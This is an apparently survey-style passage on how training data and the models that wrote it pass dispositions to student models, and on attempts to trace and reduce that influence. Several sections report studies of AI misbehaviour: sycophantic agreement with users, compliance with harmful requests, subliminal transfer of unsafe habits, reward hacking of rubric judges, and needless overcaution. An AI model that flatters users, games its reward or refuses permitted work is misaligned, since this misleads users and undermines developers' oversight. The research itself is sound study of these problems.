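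### Which training stage?

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training. Giving every copy the same test shows when a habit appeared. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. Many researchers had blamed preference training methods such as DPO, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them.

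Yang and colleagues tested three small open models on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model sides with an opinion the user has just stated, and a score of 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures habits such as validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct advice.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
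|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
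| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 points on average.

These figures don't mean that SFT caused the sycophancy. On SycEval, all three models were most sycophantic before SFT. On the Perez benchmark, OLMo's score after SFT was 85% of its final score, but SFT accounted for only 37% of the rise from the base model's score. The largest part of the rise came from the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

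ELEPHANT provides the best evidence that SFT is responsible. Scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base models and SFT, although SmolLM3 also went through another stage in between. People who answered ELEPHANT's advice questions validated the asker's feelings 19% of the time. After SFT, the three models did so 65–84% of the time, so they probably didn't learn this from answers written by ordinary people.

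Yang and colleagues note that frontier models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data and had gone through preference training themselves. Preference training may therefore have made those models sycophantic, and SFT may have passed the sycophancy on to the students. Comparing a student's checkpoints can't detect this.

The choice of test matters too. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also tested OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* and found that DPO raised its sycophancy from 12% to 32%. They used multiple-choice questions and short objections such as "Are you sure?", while SycEval's objections name a specific wrong answer and sometimes cite an invented paper. Blank and colleagues found that every model gave in more often when the objection named an answer, which may explain why OLMo often gave in on SycEval even before DPO.

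Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions during training in *Value Drifts*. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. After SFT on WildChat, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 points, and they were near their peak after only 9% of the training steps. After SFT on Alpaca, neutral answers rose by 1 point and supportive ones by 15.

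The models' changes matched their training data. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's answers are mostly neutral because GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, wrote them. The two datasets also contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers.

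Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training and report that opinions hardly changed. But on climate change, supportive answers rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another, more than the 15 points that SFT on Alpaca had added on immigration. Still, the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets mostly took the same position and differed in style. When the researchers paired answers that took opposite positions, DPO moved the model's opinions much further.

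Larger models may behave similarly. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that two Gemini models trained only with SFT did about as well on safety tests as the finished versions, although the researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families.

### Which dataset?

A single SFT stage can combine dozens of datasets by different authors. To compare them, Yang and colleagues looked for a sycophancy direction in each model's internal activations, similar to the refusal direction described earlier. Their method has three steps:

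1. Take 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model must choose between options A and B. Run each question through the model twice, once followed by the letter that agrees with the user (c⁺) and once by the other letter (c⁻). The average difference in activations, a, is the direction v.
2. Add v to the model's activations while it answers other questions, and check that its answers become more sycophantic.
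3. Run training answers through the model, average each one's activations, and measure how far they lie along v.

The formulas for the first and third steps are

v = (1/N) Σ [a(c⁺) − a(c⁻)]

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂

Here N is the number of questions, ā(x) is the average activation for training answer x, μ is the average over all training data, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with ā(x) = (1.5, 2.5), μ = (1, 2) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The score would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so this answer would be more sycophantic than average by this measure.

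Adding the direction raised a judge's rating of sycophancy from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu. For OLMo, the rating rose only from 27 to 28, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.

In each of the three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. On average, SFT and preference data scored about the same for SmolLM3 (0.025 each). Preference data scored higher for OLMo (0.066 against 0.052) and lower for Tülu (0.001 against 0.014). But SFT used 43, 17 and 7 times as many examples as preference training in the three models, so Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT exposed the models to far more sycophancy.

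Counting examples is a rough way to compare the two stages, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so DPO favored the direction. The direction may also capture more than sycophancy. Persona-related SFT datasets tended to score higher than others, and high-scoring examples often described named people and contained words like "glad" and "fun". A cheerful author could get a high score without agreeing with anyone's mistakes. Yang and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't prove a dataset caused the habit.

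Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts from a change that the researchers had noticed in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to write lies about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when also asked to use no more than 50 words. The SFT version refused in both cases.

The researchers collected 150 such requests and averaged the difference in activations between the DPO model's answer and the SFT model's answer. They then computed the same difference between the preferred and the rejected answer for each of the 378,000 DPO training pairs. They scored each pair by the cosine similarity of the two differences, so a pair scored high if they pointed in the same direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or sexual request and the rejected one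 declined. The researchers then changed the data and repeated the DPO training.

| Change to the training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer by any of four author models | 84% |

For the last row, the researchers traced a disposition to the models that wrote the answers. They dropped four of the 20 models, those whose preferred answers appeared most often among the top-ranked pairs. But this also removes much more data. If all 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of pairs, or roughly 140,000, would include at least one of the four. The researchers tried four ways of ranking the models, each of which picked a different set of four, and the 84% comes from the most successful one, so it may overstate how much those four models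 were responsible for the disposition.

*Concept Influence* (2026) extends this approach to human authors. It reports that simple methods based on activations approximate the more compute-intensive methods described in the next section and work about as well. On the OpenAssistant data, which volunteers wrote, SFT made a Qwen model better at following instructions but made its answers slightly more harmful. The paper reports that training on only the 5% of the data ranked safest improved instruction following as much, with substantially fewer harmful answers.

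All these methods require the investigator to know which habit to look for. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, a method that tries to name an unknown one. It looks for an instruction that would explain the author's answers:

1. Place 128 adjustable vectors where the model's instructions would normally go. Train only these vectors, until the model predicts the author's answers as well as possible.
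2. Ask the same model to write out its instructions in words, sentence by sentence.
3. At each sentence, keep the versions that best predict the author's answers when used as real instructions.

SALVE relies on the idea that no other instruction should fit the answers better, on average, than the one the author followed. The researchers tested it on number lists by Qwen2.5-7B teachers told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, and an earlier method built on the same idea was right in 17. Common ways of searching for an instruction, which lack the step of putting vectors into words, never succeeded. For cats, SALVE's result began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

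SALVE also worked on some datasets that didn't pass the preference on to the student, so a dataset can evidently contain information about its author that a particular student doesn't pick up. But SALVE only had to find a one-line instruction given to each dataset's author. The caution of a human expert, or of a model after months of training, may not fit into a few sentences.

### Which answer?

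Researchers usually trace a habit to particular answers by comparing gradients. The gradient of an answer is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make that answer more likely. Suppose a new answer shows the habit, for example by ending with "please see a doctor". If a training answer's gradient points in a similar direction to the new answer's, training on it makes the new answer more likely.

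TracIn adds up this similarity over copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ (g_q · g_z)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, or step size, at copy t, and the gradients are those of that copy.

Influence functions estimate what would happen if z counted slightly more and the model were trained to the end again:

Influence(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the total training loss curves upward as the weights change. Dividing by H reduces the effect of z in directions where changing the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other training answers. H has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

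TRAK avoids H. It compresses the gradients with a random projection and builds a much smaller matrix from the compressed gradients of all the training answers:

TRAK(z, q) = φ_qᵀ (Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ φ_z × (1 − p_z)

Here p_z is the probability the model gives to answer z, and φ is the compressed gradient of log(p / (1 − p)). The factor 1 − p_z reduces the score of answers to which the model already gives high probability, since it has little left to learn from them. Researchers usually average TRAK scores over several models.

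In a small example, a model has two weights and two training answers, A and B. Their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the habit's gradient is (1, 1). H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the model gives every answer a probability of 0.5. TracIn uses two saved copies of the model with the same gradients and a learning rate of 0.1. TRAK needs no compression with so few weights, and φ is 2g.

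| Method | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Influence function | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| TRAK | (2 × 4 / 16) × 0.5 = 0.25 | (2 × 2 / 4) × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 |

TracIn ranks answer A as more responsible for the disposition, while the other two formulas rank B higher. Both answers have the same cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size, so A ranks higher under TracIn only because its gradient is larger.

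*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) describes another difficulty. A long harmful answer also contains plenty of ordinary text, so methods that trace the whole answer back to the training data often point to harmless examples.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied a related method to refusals. They built a simple formula that predicts from 75 internal features how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse. They took one training step on each of 200 question-answer pairs and measured how each step changed the formula. Many pairs also affected features they weren't meant to teach, and retraining without such pairs gave accuracy up to 4.5 points higher than training on all the pairs. But on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the formula predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, only slightly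 better than the 68.0% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome.

### Why is a reward harder to trace?

In SFT, a reference answer has its own gradient, which training applies to the student. With a reference-based reward, the student usually trains only on answers it wrote itself. The basic GRPO update is proportional to

Σᵢ Aᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the student's answer i and Aᵢ is its advantage. The reference affects only the advantages.

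Suppose the student writes two hedged answers and two plain ones. A hedged reference gives each hedged answer an advantage of +1 and each plain answer −1, and a plain reference reverses the signs. If the gradient of each hedged answer has a similarity of 1 to the habit of hedging, and that of each plain answer has a similarity of 0, the update pushes toward hedging by 2 with the hedged reference and away from it by 2 with the plain one. An investigator who had saved the student's answers could swap the reference, recalculate the scores and find this difference of 4.

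References that produce the same advantages produce the same update, so the update is weak evidence of a reference's wording. The effects also build up over training. If an early reference makes hedging slightly more common, the student later writes more hedged answers, which other references then reward. Tracing the habit only to those later answers would miss the reference that started it.

The first part of the problem is finding which of the student's own answers taught it a habit. Nautiyal tested how well existing methods do this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026). He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first introducing the habit with a short round of SFT on ten examples and then reinforcing it with GRPO. During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a randomly chosen half of the student's answers could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT".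 The methods had to identify the answers that received the bonus.

He ran the experiment with three random seeds. For each method, the table shows the share of its highest-ranked answers that had received the bonus.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the habit's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| A simplified version of TRAK | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
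| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

All the methods did more than four times as well as chance, but the gradient's size alone, which contains no information about the habit, did about as well as the rest. Groups with equal rewards have zero gradient, and the bonus created differences in reward, so steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients. Among the early steps that had any gradient, no method did clearly better than chance. In this test, all the answers in a step shared one gradient, so the methods could find the right steps but not the right answers within them.

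Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each answer, using new answers from a saved copy of the model. By then, 82–93% of the answers contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the student. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability the student gave to an answer's tokens, identified the answers with the habit at least as well as any gradient method. After he corrected for fluency, the results varied by seed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the gradient's direction scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 across the three seeds, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. When he used a new set of answers from the second seed's model, the direction's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is no longer clearly better than chance.

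For all three seeds, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone resembled the gradient of the same tokens in the model's other answers, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. This is a fairly easy test, because both gradients come from the same made-up word. There was no such similarity when the comparison gradient came from placing the word at the start of an otherwise empty answer.

The experiment's bonus for one word resembles a reward for word overlap with references whose author has a favorite phrase, although the experiment didn't use written references. A political slant or a cautious tone would be harder to trace, since neither depends on a single word.

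### Does removing the answers remove the habit?

The most direct test is to remove the suspected answers, train again from the same starting point, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random answers. Nautiyal did this in an earlier, closely matched version of his experiment, in which answers could earn the bonus throughout training. Removing the answers that had received the bonus lowered the model's rate of using "QZXBT" by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 for the three seeds, while removing random answers did not change the rate.

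These reductions confirm that the bonus strengthened the habit, but they don't show that the tracing methods work, because he already knew which answers to remove. The test had only 20 questions, so the reduction of 0.15 corresponds to three of them. For the first seed, the model still used the word about 65% of the time after the removal, mainly because of the initial SFT.

To test a reference-based reward this way, a developer would remove or replace suspicious references instead of the student's answers. Replacing them with another author's answers to the same questions would be a matched-author comparison on part of the data. The test would need several seeds because runs with identical settings can differ so much.

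Rosser and Lee used the test on ordinary SFT data in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They trained a version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and picked seven habits, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

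Refusal was the only habit that targeted removal clearly reduced more than random removal did. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% of examples didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings are valid. Even deleting all bold formatting from the training answers didn't reduce how many of the model's answers used bold.

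A test in which the cause was known suggests that the methods themselves had some use. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model trained on them give harmful answers on other topics too. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of the financial advice removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
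|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC (influence functions) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge model that reads each example | 97% | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad advice, and removing it eliminated the harmful answers. Influence functions, the most elaborate method, worked barely better than removing data at random.

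Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the habits that persisted. Every example may contribute a little, or the model may have learned the habits before SFT, which then brought them out. They think the second is more likely, because training only on coding problems also produced most of the habits, including the liberal lean. The evidence on political content in pretraining data also fits this explanation. OLMo's earlier training had already included data from *Tulu 3*, so removing an author's answers from the SFT data doesn't necessarily remove that author's influence.

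By contrast, training on coding problems alone didn't increase refusal, but adding back the examples that the methods had linked to refusal did. These were small, quick training runs, and only 49% of the resulting model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98% for the published model. But Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that removing examples with unwanted properties from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

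### When no particular answer is responsible

Blank and colleagues studied a habit, giving in to users' objections, that they could trace to two models whose answers were used in training but not to particular answers. For about half of OLMo 3's 260,000 DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

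Training on those pairs produced a student that gave in 35% of the time, compared with 12% before DPO. With the preferred and rejected answers swapped, the student gave in only 0.6% of the time. The researchers then trained 15 students with other pairs of authors. The student's sycophancy rose with

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C and s_R are how often the authors of the preferred and rejected answers gave in. This ratio explained 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). DPO teaches a student to favor whatever is more typical of one author than of the other. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

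The answers looked harmless. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in to a false objection. A judge model found that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a position the user had expressed, so DPO wasn't rewarding agreement in general.

Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with Goodfire's method. Removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect on sycophancy, although the same method had cut harmful compliance by 63% in the earlier experiment. This may be partly because the data contained far more pairs than necessary. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs by the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy, so removing many pairs could have little effect even if some mattered more than others.

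Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing small sets of equal size. The researchers used the scoring method of Aden-Ali and colleagues, described earlier, to select the 25,000 pairs expected to teach the most sycophancy from those written by the two Qwen models. With OLMo's normal training settings, students trained on these pairs were no more sycophantic than those trained on 25,000 random ones. With more aggressive settings, the difference was under 3 points. The same selection method did increase sycophancy on a different preference dataset that didn't use this fixed pair of authors. The signal from the Qwen authors therefore seems to be spread fairly evenly over their answers, and an investigator would learn more by changing the authors than by searching for the worst examples.

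## Can the author's influence be reduced?

When a disposition runs evenly through an author's answers, deleting the worst answers does little to reduce its influence. Developers can also intervene before, during or after training. Researchers have mostly tested these interventions on student models trained directly on the author's text. The exceptions are rubric rewards and the GRPO runs by Liu and colleagues, who rewarded students for closeness to a Democratic or Republican reference answer.

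### Choosing and mixing authors

Picking a more capable author doesn't solve the problem. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a biased teacher outperforms every possible student, yet a student that matches the teacher's probabilities never becomes as good as it could be. In this example, no penalty for moving away from a pretrained model helps, whether large or small.

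Hu and colleagues correct the teacher first, using questions whose answers can be scored reliably. Their method cuts off a teacher's answer at a random point and takes two candidates for the next token, one from the teacher and one from the student. The pretrained model picks one and finishes the answer, and the method uses the answer's score to adjust a copy of the teacher. The student then learns from the corrected copy on other questions. They proved that this leads to the best possible student if the same correction suits both sets of questions. But if the method were applied to hedging or politics, whoever defined the score would also pass their values to the student.

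Testing an author before collecting its answers is simpler, as long as the test covers the relevant disposition. In *Imprinting*, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers performed similarly on tests of knowledge and refusals, and only their decisions in ManagerBench's risky scenarios distinguished them.

A developer can also mix answers from different authors. *Imprinting* replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's science answers with the original teacher's answers to the same questions. The table shows how often the students then chose the safe option.

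| Answers by the original teacher | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

With half the answers replaced, Qwen no longer differed significantly from a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. For Granite, this took replacing three quarters of the answers. Mixing the answers didn't significantly change accuracy on new questions.

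Mixing reference answers from different authors only helps if the authors lean in different directions, and most models share a political lean. Mixing may also fail when the model is rewarded for matching the reference, because that reward favors the more common author's position over a compromise. Adding unrelated questions is not a substitute for mixing, since Liu and colleagues' student models still exaggerated the imbalance on all five training paths.

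### Selecting answers for a trait

In 2024, Shimabucoro and colleagues proposed "active inheritance", a method that collects several answers to each question and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen measure. The answers came either from Llama-2-7B, which wrote ten per question, or from five different models. The team then fine-tuned student models on the selected answers and, as a control, on randomly chosen ones.

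| Measure and student | Before training | One author, random | One author, selected | Five authors, random | Five authors, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, Llama-2-7B | 196 | 184 | 211 | 344 | 326 |
| Length, Mixtral | 148 | 290 | 313 | 303 | 321 |
| Lexical diversity, Llama-2-7B | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Lexical diversity, Mixtral | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
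| Toxicity, Mixtral | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

The comparison with randomly chosen answers is important. With one author, Mixtral's answers grew by 165 tokens after training on the longest answers, but they also grew by 142 after training on random ones. With five authors, Llama's answers were slightly shorter after training on the longest answers than after training on random ones.

Selection worked best for toxicity, which ended up 17 to 30 points lower than with random selection. However, the training and test prompts came from the same collection of provocative texts, so the students were tested on material very similar to their training data. In one example, the trained model replaced an insulting rant with a refusal to use profanity or insults. Selecting against one disposition can evidently strengthen another, and Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't monitor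 such side effects.

Selection also can't remove a trait that no single answer shows. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student models still picked up unsafe habits after a filter removed the teacher outputs that displayed them. In eight of ten conditions, students showed more of the habit when the filter kept less of the data, although this pattern isn't statistically significant.

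### Having another model rewrite the answers

If an author's word choices carry a disposition, a different model's paraphrase might remove it. *Imprinting* tested this by having untrained copies of the three student models rewrite the teachers' science answers. It kept only the questions whose rewritten answers were all still correct.

Whichever model rewrote the answers, every student model still chose the safe option more often when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers than when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. The size of the gap depended on the rewriter. With Granite as the student, it was 23.5 points without rewriting, 22.2 when Qwen rewrote the answers, 14.7 when Ministral did and 7.3 when Granite did. The gap may persist partly because paraphrases reuse so much vocabulary. When Qwen rewrote the answers, over 90% of the words at divergence tokens still appeared somewhere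 in the new text.

The model that rewrote the answers also influenced the student. Qwen chose the safe option in about 21% of scenarios after training on the original teacher's answers as rewritten by Ministral, and in about 54% after training on them as rewritten by Granite. That 33-point difference is larger than the 27.7-point difference between the Qwen students trained on the two opposed teachers. A developer would also struggle to predict the direction of the shift, because Granite's rewriting made Qwen more harm-avoiding even though Granite had chosen the safe option less often than Qwen before training.

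Rewriting can work better on other traits, but it can also reduce the model's abilities more. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that paraphrasing cut an inherited animal preference from 34% to 5%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 78% to 53%.

### Changing how the student trains

Prasanna and colleagues had more success with two changes that kept the gains in mathematics. The first was to train on a smaller set of answers, repeated more times. The second, inoculation prompting, puts an instruction such as "You love owls" before the training questions. Because the instruction already accounts for the teacher's habit, training changes the student's own preferences less. The developer removes the instruction after training. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out, inoculation prompting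 requires knowing which trait the teacher might pass on.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, describe a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It adds a penalty to the usual SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss + λ × KL(starting model, student)

The KL term measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls linearly to 0 over the other two.

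They tested the method on step-by-step mathematics answers written by teacher models with a favorite animal. Averaged over five small models, ordinary SFT raised the probability of naming that animal by 3.3 points, and SFT with the penalty raised it by 0.9. Mathematics scores rose by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. The penalty reduced the improvement in mathematics much more for Llama-3-8B, from 34.8 to 27.5 points. Applying the penalty early worked better than applying it late.

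In these tests, the teacher and student were the same model, and the trait came from an instruction. A disposition from a different model might be harder to separate from the skill. The penalty also keeps the student close to its earlier habits, including any that the developer wanted to change. Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss is more selective, but it removed only part of the harm-avoidance gap.

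### Replacing references with rubrics

Under a reference-based reward, a developer can score the student's answer against a rubric instead of comparing its wording with the reference. Suppose the reference says that a medicine "is probably safe but ask your doctor". A rubric based on it might require the answer to call the medicine safe and recommend seeing a doctor. The student then gains nothing by copying the author's phrasing, and "probably" no longer affects the score unless the rubric writer makes it a criterion. But the student still has to recommend seeing a doctor, because the author thought that was important. If the author never mentions the medicine's price, the rubric probably won't reward mentioning it.

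Gunjal and colleagues note that the quality of their rubrics depends on the quality of the references. Writing rubrics without a reference would remove the reference's influence, but doing so lowered their student's score on medical conversations. Using one generic rubric for all questions also did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

Rubrics can introduce new habits too. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it could go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined rubrics that a model had generated from reference answers. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, at 76.1% to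 22.5%.

After the student was trained on medical questions using GRPO and a strong judge, three frontier models compared its answers with those it gave before training. When given the rubric, they chose the trained student's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they chose the earlier answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained student gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness. A developer who avoids one author's style this way could therefore end up with a student that pads its answers.

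The judge's own preferences also matter. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave answers a bonus for one planted feature at a time: certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. The student learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It scored 36.1 on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus and 47.4 with no bonus. Real judges' preferences are probably weaker than these bonuses, but they could still bring back a tone that the rubric removed.

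If the author is also the judge, it may regain influence more directly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges favor their own answers even on criteria that a program can check. On HealthBench, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. None of these rubric studies compared students whose references came from different authors, so nobody has measured how much of an author's influence rubrics remove.

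### Training the student again

A developer who discovers an unwanted disposition after training can try to correct it with more training. *Imprinting* tried two kinds of safety training on the same 5,000 questions. SFT used safe answers, and DPO used pairs of answers with the safer one marked as preferred. The table shows how often each student chose the safe option.

| Student and teacher | No safety training | SFT | DPO |
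|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original teacher | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, original teacher | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 4.1% | 65.5% |

SFT made matters much worse. After SFT, the students also complied with 60–65% of harmful requests, up from 7–21%, and their accuracy on knowledge questions fell by 13 to 27 points. This may be because SFT trains the student to copy everything about the new answers, including their author's other habits, while DPO trains it only on the differences between the answers in each pair.

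DPO raised harm avoidance in all four students, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still scored lower than the others. The gap shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite and only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen. DPO pairs written to resemble ManagerBench scenarios were no better at closing it. DPO also increased needless caution in the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student, which went ahead in only 75.4% of scenarios that put only property at risk, down from 92.7%.

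Liu and colleagues tried to remove political slants from eleven Llama models trained by SFT on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. The models' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then trained each model further, looking for a mixture that would bring its agreement back to 0.5.

A second round of SFT on between 40% and 60% Democratic answers always worked. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. This follows from the formula for DPO's endpoint, in which a balanced mix leaves the starting odds unchanged. Suppose a model favors the Republican answer by 1,000 to 1. With β = 0.1, returning to even odds requires (p / (1 − p))¹⁰ = 1,000, so the share p of Democratic answers must be about 0.67. In the experiment, the most Republican model came close to an even split when trained on 70% Democratic answers.

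GRPO couldn't correct that model at all. The model stayed Republican even when every target answer was Democratic, probably because it almost never produced a Democratic answer that the reward could reinforce.

Combining DPO and GRPO often made a slant even harder to remove. The table shows how many of the eleven starting models never reached an even split with any mixture.

| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
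|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

These models had gone through two stages of slanted training before the corrective stage, which may explain part of the difficulty. The test also covered only questions from the training data, and the students had partly learned option numbers instead of opinions.

Even a successful correction may not last. Liu and colleagues gave finished Llama models 40 more examples with the other party's answers. Where later training had reversed a model's slant, 35–37% of the answers switched back in models trained in two stages and 62–83% in those trained in three. Only 20–28% switched in models that had leaned the same way throughout.

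### When developers want the influence

Developers don't always want to remove an author's influence, because they also choose authors for their values. A physician's habit of recommending a check-up, for example, may be what they are paying for. Liu and colleagues aimed for equal agreement with two political parties, but a developer could reasonably prefer a model that declines to take sides or one that reflects its users' opinions.

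Choosing the right author can sometimes work as well as correcting the model later. After SFT on answers by *Imprinting*'s harm-avoiding teacher, Qwen chose the safe option in 58.7% of scenarios, compared with 52.1% after SFT on the original teacher's answers followed by DPO. Both versions were about equally willing to go ahead when only property was at risk. DPO worked better for Granite, which chose the safe option in 72.5% of scenarios after DPO and 51.5% with the harm-avoiding teacher. The harm-avoiding teacher also did not improve refusals in Qwen, which still complied with 22.0% of harmful requests, compared with 7.0% after DPO.
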